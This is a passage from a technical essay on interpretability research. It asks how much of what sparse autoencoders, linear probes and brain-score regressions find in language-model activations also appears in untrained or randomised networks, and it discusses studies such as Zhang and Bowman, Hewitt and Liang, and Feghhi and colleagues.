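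The autoencoders were trained on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of web text and 32 latents per dimension. In the headline results, the best handicapped autoencoder scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary one. It scored 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini used a latent's description to sort 100 passages into those where the latent fires and those where it doesn't. Sparse probing picks the one latent that best separates two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and tests how well a classifier does with that latent alone. Guessing would score 0.5 on both of these tests.

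Causal editing changes the model's activations. The experimenters replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then check whether the model places Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The score averages success at the intended change with success at leaving everything else unchanged.

The headline pairs don't all come from the same handicapped autoencoder. These are the results for one type of autoencoder at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 latents firing per token:

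| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 for probing comes from the random decoder, which does badly at editing, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the nearly random decoder, which does worse at probing. The random encoder does worse than the trained autoencoder everywhere, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Across all layers and models, with three training runs each, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. "Match", the word Korznikov and colleagues use, is therefore too strong in general, though the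 gaps in probing and editing are often small.

At layer 19 of the same model, all the autoencoders get editing scores between 0.49 and 0.51, too close to distinguish them. An edit that did nothing would also score about 0.5, the average of complete failure at the intended change and complete success at leaving the rest alone. Most likely, none of the autoencoders, trained or not, allowed useful edits at that layer.

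The handicapped autoencoders are also less random than they sound. The two with a restricted decoder have a free encoder, so they can learn when each latent should fire, and the interpretability score depends only on that. The directions of the random decoder in the table came from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction orthogonal to that start, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a latent held to the 0.8 limit could still align with a real feature far better than chance. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature having a cosine of at least 0.8 to any of the starting directions is practically zero, but an autoencoder may not need that much alignment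 to pass their tests. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves room for a cosine of only about 0.3, the probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. That supports their view that scoring well on these two metrics requires little of the decoder.

This does not show whether the language model learned the structure, because all the activations came from trained networks. A latent with a random direction may still fire on something that training put there. Heap and colleagues varied the network and trained the autoencoder as usual, so their comparison does test what training the network contributed. The two results are compatible because text contains many easily described patterns on which latents can fire, so explanation scores can be insensitive to the quality of both the network and the dictionary.

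Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents. When every feature was equally common, the TopK type recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. For one of them, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

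They then made some features much more common than others, as in real text. All four types now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them the most frequent. In a language model, the identities of common tokens are among the most frequent features. If autoencoders behave the same way on real activations, they will tend to learn those identities before rarer features that the layers have computed.

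## What can probes read from an untrained network?

In a transformer with random weights, sparse autoencoders mostly find features that represent individual tokens. Probes can recover more because they learn from labels. If a label goes with particular words, a probe can learn to predict it from activations that identify those words. On some standard tasks, a probe on an untrained network scores within a few points of one on a trained network.

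### Untrained sentence encoders

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, introduced ten probing tasks for simple properties of sentences. They used them to compare three kinds of encoder (networks that turn a sentence into one vector) trained in eight different ways. They also probed encoders with random weights. According to Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, the random encoders beat many of the trained ones on several tasks, including predicting which words a sentence contains.

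Zhang and Bowman studied LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and carry a running state. They trained some to translate, predict the next word, reproduce their input or predict neighbouring sentences, and left others at their random initial weights. They then trained classifiers with one hidden layer to predict, from each word's activations, its part of speech (45 possible tags) and its supertag, a label with 1,327 possible values that specifies how the word combines with others in the sentence. As a baseline that needs no network, they gave each word the tag it had most often in the labelled data.

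| Accuracy (%) | Part of speech, all labels | Part of speech, 1% of labels | Supertags, all labels | Supertags, 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained network | 97.0 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 83.9 |
| Untrained network, first layer | 93.8 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 62.0 |
| Most frequent tag for each word | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |

When the probe was trained on all the labels, the untrained network beat the most-frequent-tag baseline by 4 points on parts of speech and 14 on supertags. The probe must have used the context, since the baseline already predicts as well as it can from the word alone. Zhang and Bowman suggested that a random LSTM keeps the neighbouring words readable, and that the probe memorises which combinations of words go with each tag. Memorising combinations takes many examples, and with 1% of the labels, about 400 sentences, the untrained network fell below the baseline, while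 the trained one lost only 2 points on parts of speech.

One experiment used classifiers to identify a neighbouring word from an activation, choosing from about a thousand fairly common words. The classifiers did better on activations from untrained networks than on those from any trained network. Training made neighbouring words harder to identify and grammatical tags easier to predict.

Some patterns that look like results of training also appeared in the untrained networks. The first layer of the untrained LSTMs predicted parts of speech better than the second, at about 94% versus 90%. Earlier work had found the same pattern in trained translation models, but it may not mean that training puts grammar in the lower layer. When the probes were trained on all the labels, every network trained to reproduce its input did worse than the untrained ones on both tasks.

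### Control tasks and selectivity

If probes can memorise words, researchers need to know how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with control tasks, which give each word a fixed random label, as in the month-name example. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew the random labels from the real set of tags. If "run" draws the tag for adjectives, it is an adjective in both "a long run" and "they run". Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

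$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the linguistic task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

The main example is part-of-speech tagging from the first layer of ELMo, a pretrained LSTM language model. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the control task, which uses random tags, so its selectivity (the difference between the two) was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Because the larger probe could memorise nearly all of the control task, its accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence of what the activations encode. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units kept accuracy on the real tags at 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

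Hewitt and Liang also ran the linear probe on an LSTM with random weights that received ELMo's trained word vectors. The control accuracies below follow from the other two columns:

| Activations | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM on trained word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

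Probes predict parts of speech hardly more accurately from ELMo's second layer than from the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang argue that the second layer nevertheless represents parts of speech in a way the untrained network does not. Word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so they reason that the probe must get its accuracy from properties that emerged in the trained layers. Zhang and Bowman similarly found that training makes neighbouring words harder to recover. But Hewitt and Liang's argument is indirect, since nearly all of the difference in selectivity comes from accuracy on the control task.

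The untrained LSTM itself has a selectivity of 20.6. Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the probed property, but here the likely source is the trained word vectors. These place nouns near other nouns, which helps a probe predict real tags but not random ones. High selectivity can therefore rule out pure memorising by the probe without showing that any layer learned something.

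The gap was wider for finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a task that relies more on context. The untrained LSTM scored 79.9% with a selectivity of −4.3, while ELMo's first layer scored 89.7% with a selectivity of 6.7.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) probes a language model by prompting it. This method reached 74.48% accuracy on randomly assigned part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. Judged by selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, it would be the worst of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore disputes the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe.

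A control task can also test for cues other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by reading position. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. Position alone didn't explain the probes' success, since all 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, on average by 0.284 in area under the ROC curve for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

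### What information theory leaves for a probe to show

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made a more basic objection to probing. Suppose $T$ is a property such as a part of speech, $S$ is the sentence and $R$ is the network's activations for the whole sentence. The information that the activations hold about the property is

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

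where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property in bits and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains of it once the activations are known. Since layers can't add information about the sentence, $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. If no two sentences have the same activations, the layers lose none either, and the two quantities are equal.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different sentences produce different activations, and a theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues later justified this for transformer language models. The activations of a trained network and a random one therefore both contain as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself.

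Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that the activations encode linguistic structure or has just learned the task itself. Pimentel and colleagues reject this distinction. They argue that if probing estimates information, a probe that learns the task better gives a better estimate, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. They also object to penalising memorisation, since word learning is part of knowing a language. They point out that the best possible "probe" for a control task is a lookup table with no trained parameters.

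Hewitt and Liang found that their larger probe often mislabelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural, and suspected that it combined features the network keeps separate. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe made fewer mistakes overall, so the simpler one is more likely to mislead. Their argument is reasonable for estimating the total information, but attributing the probe's accuracy to the network's layers requires limiting what the probe can compute itself.

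Instead of control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues proposed measuring how many more bits of information the activations provide than a vector that depends only on the word, for which they used fastText embeddings. They trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. They applied the method to multilingual BERT in eleven languages.

In English, a word's part of speech has 3.61 bits of uncertainty. The word vector leaves 0.39 bits and BERT leaves 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT gained over the word vector in five of the eleven languages, by at most 8.8% (in Korean), and came out slightly worse in the other six. BERT can't actually contain less of this information than the word vector, so those losses must come from imperfect probes and limited data. For the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, BERT gained in every language, by at most about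 12% (in English). These percentages look small partly because they are shares of the total uncertainty. That 12% gain was 0.55 bits, more than half of the 1.00 bit that the word vector left.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would only tell researchers about language, for instance how much the rest of the sentence helps in tagging a word. An imperfect probe can still show how easily the information can be extracted, but they know of no satisfactory definition of ease of extraction and urge the field to define it more rigorously. The 1% columns in Zhang and Bowman's results give one concrete measure. A trained and an untrained network can hold the same information about parts of speech, yet a probe trained on 400 labelled sentences reaches 94.8% on the first and 74.5% on the second. Such results depend on the kind of probe and the number of labels, so researchers have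 to specify both when they make claims about extraction.

### Three tasks against a hundred random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared probes on trained transformers with probes on 100 randomised ones, using the Monte Carlo test that ranks the trained network among the randomised networks. All three experiments used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests a probe on each part after training it on the other nine.

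| Task | Trained network | What the random draws changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, 1,000 sentences | BERT-base | The whole network | No layer significantly better than the random networks |
| Part of speech, 500 sentences | BERT-base | The whole network | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | The layers, with trained embeddings kept | Significantly better by the final layers |

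For sentiment, the researchers averaged the activations of all the tokens in a sentence at each layer and trained a linear probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Probes on the random BERTs also did well, probably because the averaged activations still record which words occurred, and words like "awful" and "wonderful" are strong clues to sentiment. The trained network's advantage grew clearly towards the later layers but was not significant at any layer. If the significance threshold was the usual 0.05, at least five of the 100 random networks matched or beat the trained one at each layer.

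The part-of-speech probes used one classifier per layer for all tokens and tags, trained on a subset of CoNLL-2003, a labelled collection of text. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found. It was significantly higher than in the random networks only in these layers, and the gap was much smaller than the gap over always guessing the most common tag. The random networks' embeddings were also random, so they did not group nouns or verbs together, but the probes could still learn the tags of words that occurred in the training sentences.

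This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and Bowman's results. Their untrained LSTM was 20 points behind the best trained network with about 400 labelled sentences, and the BERT probes had 450. One would expect a gap that large to show up at most of BERT's layers. The studies used different networks, probes and texts, and neither tested which of these differences matters.

The places experiment used a dataset from earlier work on whether language models represent space and time. The researchers averaged the activations over each place name's tokens and trained a ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large weights) to predict the place's coordinates. $R^2$ was about 0.45 on the embeddings and 0.38 after the random layers, and the trained layers clearly outperformed the random ones only towards the end of the network.

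The most impressive-looking result in this experiment, an effect size of about 100 compared with random guessing, came from the embeddings, before any layer had run. A researcher who used guessing as the only baseline would have found very strong evidence for a map in the activations at every layer, but could not have told how much of it the layers had contributed.

One hundred random draws are too few for any layer to pass a Bonferroni correction across BERT's twelve layers, so the results are significant only when each layer is considered individually.

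### The gain over the null, and what a failed test means

Even a random network receives the full text, so part of a probe's margin over guessing comes from the words themselves and from what the architecture does with them. *Dead Salmons* argues for measuring the trained network's gain over a randomised network of the same architecture. In the places experiment, subtracting 0.38 from the final layers' $R^2$ gives a fair estimate of what the trained layers add to the probe's score.

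For the same reason, a failed test doesn't show that the information is missing. The BERT layers that failed the part-of-speech test do contain information about parts of speech, as the paper stresses. Probes can also read it from the random networks, so its presence doesn't distinguish the trained network from them. By the argument of Pimentel and colleagues, any network that keeps sentences distinct must contain this information.

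A failed test doesn't establish that the gain is zero. Suppose a probe scores 80% on the trained network, and probes on random networks average 76% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. These figures are invented but plausible for a thousand sentences. About one random network in eighteen would reach 80%, so the $p$-value would be around 0.06 and the test would fail at the 0.05 threshold, even if the 4-point gain were real. An interval for the gain would be more informative than the test result. If it ran from −1 to 9 points, the size of the gain would remain largely unknown.

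The probe may also be too weak, or have too little data, to use what the layers have computed. In the sentiment experiment, each probe had about 900 training sentences and 768 numbers per sentence, so it could easily have fitted noise. Averaging over tokens may also have blurred something that BERT represents clearly at one position. The result shows that this probe, with this much data, didn't distinguish BERT from a random network, but it doesn't show whether training created some representation of sentiment in BERT.

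### A target that the tokens don't give away

The targets in all three tasks depend heavily on which words are present. *Dead Salmons* suggests contrasting them with a target that a linear probe can't read from the tokens. The board in Othello is close to such a target.

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A new disc flips every opposing disc that lies in an unbroken line between it and another disc of the same colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), which studied the same network, reports that it has 8 layers, 512 dimensions and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc.

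The four central squares are full when the game starts, so they have no tokens of their own. Suppose black opens at C5, which turns the white disc on D5 black. D5 turns white again if white answers at C6, but stays black if white answers at C4. The colour of D5 therefore depends on moves to other squares. A short list of cases would be enough to predict it after two moves, but after thirty moves it can depend on a long chain of flips, each of which depends on the board at that point.

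*Emergent World Representations* measured how often a network's top prediction was an illegal Othello move. The rate was 93.29% for an untrained network, 5.17% for a network trained on championship games and 0.01% for one trained on synthetic games. To rule out memorisation, the researchers also trained a network on 20 million games that included none of the test sequences, and its error rate was 0.02%. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) later used the same measure for other language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and added a test that requires models to produce two moves at a time.

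These error rates show that training taught the networks to play legally, but they aren't a baseline for a probe that reads the board from the activations. An untrained network's last step uses random weights to turn activations into predictions, so the network would play badly even if its activations held a perfect record of the game. A probe replaces that last step with one trained to read the board.

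Some of the board is easy to read from a random network. A square other than the central four is full exactly when its token has occurred, and random attention keeps a rough record of which tokens have occurred. By the earlier estimate of $\sqrt{d/t}$, a single move stands out from the average by a factor of about 4 after 30 moves in 512 dimensions, so a linear probe should detect it. After 30 moves, a probe that detected which squares were full but guessed the colour of each disc would get the 30 empty squares right and half of the 34 full ones. That is 47 of 64, or 73%, and the average over a whole game is about the same.

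A probe could thus reach 73% accuracy on the board from the list of moves alone, although always answering "empty" would score only 47% at that point in the game. The flips matter only for the remaining 27%. A probing study of Othello can make a sharper comparison by scoring only the colours of full squares, which a probe has to guess if it knows which squares are full but not the flips. If probes on the trained network do much better on these squares than the same probes on randomised copies, the words in the input could not explain the difference, although they explain much of the sentiment and part-of-speech results.

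## Why did untrained language models predict brain activity?

Neuroscientists use the same kind of regression as probing studies, but to predict the brain activity of people reading or hearing a text. Untrained transformers did surprisingly well at this too, and some researchers took that as a sign that the transformer architecture itself is brain-like. Later work found simpler explanations, including sentence length, position, repeated words and a flaw in how several studies had split their data.

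### What a brain score measures

The experimenters give a language model the same text that volunteers read or hear in a brain scanner. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, a slow and indirect sign of neural activity, in voxels, which are cubes of brain tissue a few millimetres wide. Each sentence then has a vector of activations from the model and one measured response per voxel. The experimenters fit a linear regression from the activations to each voxel's responses on part of the data, then predict the responses in the rest. The brain score measures how close those predictions come. Some studies use a correlation, others the out-of-sample

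$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}_M}{\mathrm{MSE}_I},$$

where $\mathrm{MSE}_M$ is the regression's mean squared error on held-out data and $\mathrm{MSE}_I$ is the error from always predicting the average response in the training data. A score of 0 means that the activations didn't help, and a negative score means that they made the predictions worse.

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) scored 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, scored highest, and on one dataset it accounted for 100% of the "explainable" variance. Brain recordings are noisy, so researchers divide a model's score by a ceiling, an estimate of how well the best possible model of an average person would do. Most of the later argument concerns one fMRI dataset, for which *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human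 Brain Responses to Language* (Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2024) gives a ceiling of 0.32. On that dataset, a model scores 100% if its predictions correlate with the recordings at only 0.32.

Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* that training improved brain scores by about 50% on average, so untrained networks already reached roughly two thirds of the trained score. Because these networks have learned nothing, their architecture seems the obvious cause. Some researchers went further and suggested that the human cortex may also start out with enough structure to make language quick to learn.

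### The regressions of Feghhi and colleagues

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same three datasets. They concentrated on the Pereira dataset, which contains fMRI recordings of people reading short passages one sentence at a time, with one scan per sentence. Nine people read 384 sentences in one experiment, and six people read 243 in the other. They analysed the language network, the voxels that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words.

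They described each sentence with several sets of features, from very simple to complex:

| Feature set | What it contains | Numbers per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position | Which sentence of the passage it is | 4 |
| Sentence length | How many words it has | 1 |
| Word vectors | One fixed vector per content word, summed, with pronouns replaced by what they refer to | 1,024 |
| Sense vectors | The same, but with separate vectors for, say, the animal and the computer "mouse" | 1,024 |
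| Syntax vectors | GPT2-XL's activations averaged over 100 sentences with the same grammar but different content words | 1,600 |
| GPT2-XL | The sum of the activations of the sentence's tokens at one layer | 1,600 |

They then fitted regressions on combinations of these sets to find out how much GPT2-XL adds once the simpler features are in. With 1,600 numbers per sentence and at most 384 sentences, an ordinary regression can fit its training data perfectly and still predict badly. Ridge regression helps, but a single penalty on all the squared weights puts small feature sets at a disadvantage. Suppose a prediction should rise by 1. One feature, such as sentence length, needs a weight of 1 for this, at a cost of 1. If 1,600 features all carry the same signal, each can take a weight of 1/1,600, at a total cost of 1/1,600, so the regression prefers the large set even though the small one would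 do. Feghhi and colleagues therefore used banded ridge regression, in which each set $g$ has its own penalty $\lambda_g$:

$$\min_{b}\; \Big\| y - \sum_g X_g b_g \Big\|^2 + \sum_g \lambda_g \|b_g\|^2 .$$

Here $y$ holds one voxel's responses, $X_g$ the features and $b_g$ their weights. Validation data determine the penalties. (Sentence position and length shared one.)

To measure how much of a language model's predictivity a set of simpler features $M$ accounts for, they defined

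$$\Omega(M) = \left(1 - \frac{R^{2*}_{M+\mathrm{LLM}} - R^{2*}_{M}}{R^2_{\mathrm{LLM}}}\right) \times 100\%.$$

The numerator is what the language model adds to the simple features, and the denominator is what it predicts on its own. The asterisk means that each voxel's score comes from its best-scoring subset of the features, because extra features can make predictions worse. For the combined score, every subset had to include the language model. If the model adds nothing, $\Omega$ is 100%. In the 384-sentence experiment, position, length and word vectors reached an $R^2$ of 0.0285, adding GPT2-XL raised it to 0.0362, and GPT2-XL alone reached 0.0315. These averages give an $\Omega$ of about 76%. The paper reports 81.2% because it computes a percentage for each participant, caps it at 100% and then averages.

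### How a random network records sentence length

The activations of an untrained GPT2-XL depend on sentence length because of the GELU, a smooth version of the ReLU used in its MLPs. Like the ReLU, the GELU has a positive average output even when its inputs average to zero. For normally distributed inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is $1/(2\sqrt{\pi}) \approx 0.28$. The MLP's second matrix is the same for every token, so it maps this offset to the same vector $v$ each time. After the first layer, token $i$ has the activation $v + u_i$, where $u_i$ depends on the token and averages to roughly zero.

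Each scan covers a whole sentence, so Feghhi and colleagues added up the activations of its tokens. For a sentence of $n$ tokens the sum is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (v + u_i) = n v + \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i .$$

The first term grows in proportion to $n$, while the second grows only as $\sqrt{n}$ and points mostly in other directions. A linear regression can therefore estimate sentence length from the component along $v$. If the experimenters took the mean instead of the sum, the first term would be the same for every sentence and this signal would disappear.

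Sentence position comes from GPT-2's position embeddings. The opening sentence of every passage covers roughly the first dozen positions, so the sum over its tokens always includes about the same position embeddings.

The layers at which the random networks scored best fit this account. Feghhi and colleagues drew ten random versions of GPT2-XL and kept the best layer of each. In the 384-sentence experiment, where sentence position mattered most, the best layer was the embedding layer, which comes before any MLP, in six of the ten versions. In the 243-sentence experiment, where length mattered most, the best layer was layer 1 in five versions, layer 2 in four and layer 5 in one.

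### Five numbers against an untrained transformer

In both experiments, sentence position and sentence length, five numbers in all, predicted the brain responses better than any combination that included untrained GPT2-XL. They accounted for 98.4% of the untrained model's predictivity ($\Omega$) in the experiment with 384 sentences and 100% in the one with 243.

An average across voxels could hide a few that the untrained network predicts well, so Feghhi and colleagues tested each voxel separately, comparing the squared errors with and without the network. Adding it significantly improved predictions for 1.83% of voxels in one experiment and 1.33% in the other, less than the 5% expected by chance at their threshold if the two regressions were equally good. No voxel remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Errors on neighbouring sentences are correlated, which makes false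 positives more likely in this test, so the negative result is more convincing.

A second dataset, Fedorenko, came from electrodes on the brains of five people who read 52 eight-word sentences, one word at a time. Here the simple features were a number that rises with each word and a smoothed label for the word's position. Adding the untrained network to these features significantly improved predictions for three of the 97 electrodes before correction for multiple comparisons, and for none afterward. Even for trained GPT2-XL, word position accounted for 81.6% of the predictivity.

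### Scans that resemble their neighbours

Schrimpf and colleagues had also assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so the first and third sentences of a passage could be in the training set and the second in the test set. Brain scans taken seconds apart are similar for reasons unrelated to language, such as a reader's drifting attention. A regression can exploit this similarity using features that only identify the passage a sentence comes from.

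Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features that contains no information about words. They gave each sentence its own dimension, with a 1 there and 0 elsewhere, and then blurred the numbers within each passage, so that sentences from the same passage have similar vectors and sentences from different passages have perpendicular ones. With shuffled data, this model outscored trained GPT2-XL in both experiments and accounted for 81.5% and 62.7% of GPT2-XL's predictivity. In the third dataset, Blank, five people listened to stories while a scanner took an image every two seconds. The model's $R^2$ on this dataset was about 104 times that of GPT2-XL.

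Holding out whole passages or stories fixes this problem. The blurred labels then score zero, because a new passage has dimensions that were absent from the regression's training data. On the Pereira data, GPT2-XL's early and late layers did best with shuffled data, but its middle layers did best with whole passages held out. With whole stories held out, GPT2-XL predicted brain activity on the Blank stories no better than chance. Earlier studies of those stories had found that untrained GPT2-XL did better than the trained version.

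*Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, which shares several co-authors with the 2021 study, reports a similar drop, from about 0.35 to 0.10, when whole passages are held out. It notes that new passages are also harder because they bring new topics, so the similarity of neighbouring scans may not explain the whole drop.

Feghhi and colleagues compared the blurred labels only with trained GPT2-XL, but an untrained transformer should benefit from shuffling too. It receives a passage's earlier sentences as context, and its random attention averages them into every later token, so its activations for sentences from the same passage are similar.

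### What was left for the trained model

With whole passages held out, these are the shares of trained GPT2-XL's predictivity that the simpler features accounted for as Feghhi and colleagues added them one set at a time:

| Features | 384 sentences | 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Position and length | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus sense vectors | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus syntax vectors | 89.9% | 97.8% |

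Training clearly matters here, since position and length are no longer enough. Most of the rest, though, comes from word vectors, which are learned but don't depend on context. The word vectors in the table came from averaging a trained transformer's activations. Replacing them with GloVe vectors, while leaving the pronouns unchanged, gave similar shares of 85.4% and 90.1%. Word senses and grammar, which do require context, added less than 10 points in either experiment.

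$\Omega$ counts everything the simple features share with the language model as explained by the simple features, which can understate the model's contribution. For example, if the first sentence of every passage introduces a topic, a brain response to new topics will look like a response to position 1. The data are also noisy, and GPT2-XL's $R^2$ was between 0.03 and 0.04, so a regression with 1,600 features may not use all the information in those features. Feghhi and colleagues say that the gap between simple and complex features may be much larger in datasets with more recordings per person.

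### Is there still a case for the architecture?

Hosseini and colleagues found that an untrained model's score depends on how one draws its random weights. They compared two untrained GPT-2 models with the same architecture. The model with the default initial weights from a standard software library predicted the Pereira responses well above chance. The other model, with every weight drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, scored about zero, so the architecture alone was not enough. They suggest that developers build useful biases into initial weights, much as evolution may build them into the brain before any learning. Their regressions also used shuffled data, so the better score may partly reflect how similar that network's activations were for sentences from the same passage.

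A group at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, made a stronger claim for the architecture. According to EPFL's *New preprint* (2024), the group attributed the success of untrained models to tokenisation and the aggregation of tokens, and built a simple untrained network, SUMA, that matched brain data as well as the best models did. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, count this work among the studies that used shuffled data. Aggregation also blends a passage's earlier sentences into its later ones, so SUMA's scores would be better evidence if they persisted when whole passages were held out and the regression included position and length.

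Hadidi and colleagues ran that test on untrained GPT2-XL, using all three datasets. The original study used the activation of each sentence's last token, which does not involve the sum that records length, so they compared the last token, the mean and the sum. Two simple features, position and word rate (the number of words per scan), accounted for more than 98% of the untrained network's predictivity in every dataset. The network did not significantly improve on these features' predictions for any voxel, electrode or region. They also compared 45 models and found that transformers that attend only to earlier tokens had no consistent advantage over those that attend in both directions, or over recent recurrent networks.

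In a review of an earlier version, Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, agreed that shuffling is a mistake but warned against generalising from these datasets, which are small and use unusually simple texts. The choice of voxels could also favour the simple features. A test that contrasts sentences with made-up words picks voxels that respond strongly to all sentences, but a language model's advantage can only appear where responses differ between sentences. He also found that the preprint had normalised its features over the whole dataset, which leaks information from the test data. The published version normalises them using only the training data, and the results for the untrained network stayed the same. It lists the choice of voxels as a limitation and restricts its conclusions to the three datasets.

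### Repeated words in an audiobook

Pasquiou and colleagues used a larger dataset, in which 51 people listened to all of *The Little Prince* in nine recordings of about ten minutes each. They always tested the regression on a recording left out of training, so neighbouring scans could not leak from training to test. They also trained their own small models on the same text with the same vocabulary, removing most of the differences found between off-the-shelf models.

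Every untrained model predicted brain activity better than chance, but the transformers did worst. A table of random vectors, one per word, did as well as an untrained LSTM, with an average correlation of about 0.063 in the most reliable quarter of the voxels. The correlation was 0.007 lower than the LSTM's for a four-layer untrained BERT and 0.016 lower for a four-layer untrained GPT-2. Adding random layers to GPT-2 also made its predictions worse.

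Pasquiou and colleagues think that the untrained models mostly capture repeated words. The brain responds similarly each time it hears "the", and a table of random word vectors gives "the" the same vector each time, so the regression can learn the response in one recording and reuse it in another. A random transformer mixes the surrounding words into the vector, which makes two occurrences of "the" less alike, so by this account its attention layers should make prediction harder. The regressions contained only the models' activations, with no separate feature for word rate, so word rate could also account for part of the score.

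Training helped every model, and it helped the transformers most. In the two-layer versions, it raised the correlation by 0.045 for GPT-2, 0.044 for BERT and 0.031 for the LSTM, compared with 0.015 for the word vectors. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, likewise reported that the match between model and brain representations is specific to models trained on human language.

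Training also helped most in mostly different brain areas from those the untrained models predicted best. For an LSTM, GPT-2 and BERT, Pasquiou and colleagues marked the 10% of voxels that each untrained model predicted best and the 10% where training helped it most. They found only 18% overlap between the areas common to all three models in the first group and those common to all three in the second. The areas where training helped most were similar across the models, and they resembled the areas where a trained LSTM, which uses context, outperformed trained word vectors, which don't.

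## Which shapes in activations come from word co-occurrence?

Most of what training added to GPT2-XL's predictions of brain activity came from word vectors, which ignore context. Word vectors may also account for some well-known shapes in activations. When researchers plot a language model's activations for the twelve months, the points form a circle in calendar order. The years of recent history form a smooth curve, and linear probes can read the latitude and longitude of places. Words in a hierarchy, such as "animal", "bird" and "fish", also seem to be arranged in a regular way.

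Random embeddings would show none of these shapes, since they place "March" no closer to "April" than to "teaspoon". Training must therefore have produced them, though not necessarily in a deep network. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, argue that the shapes follow from how often words occur near one another, and that a model with no attention layers learns them too.

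### Vectors from a table of co-occurrences

Their argument starts from a table with a row and a column for every word. If $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding $i$ and $j$ as a pair within a short stretch of text, the entry for the two words is

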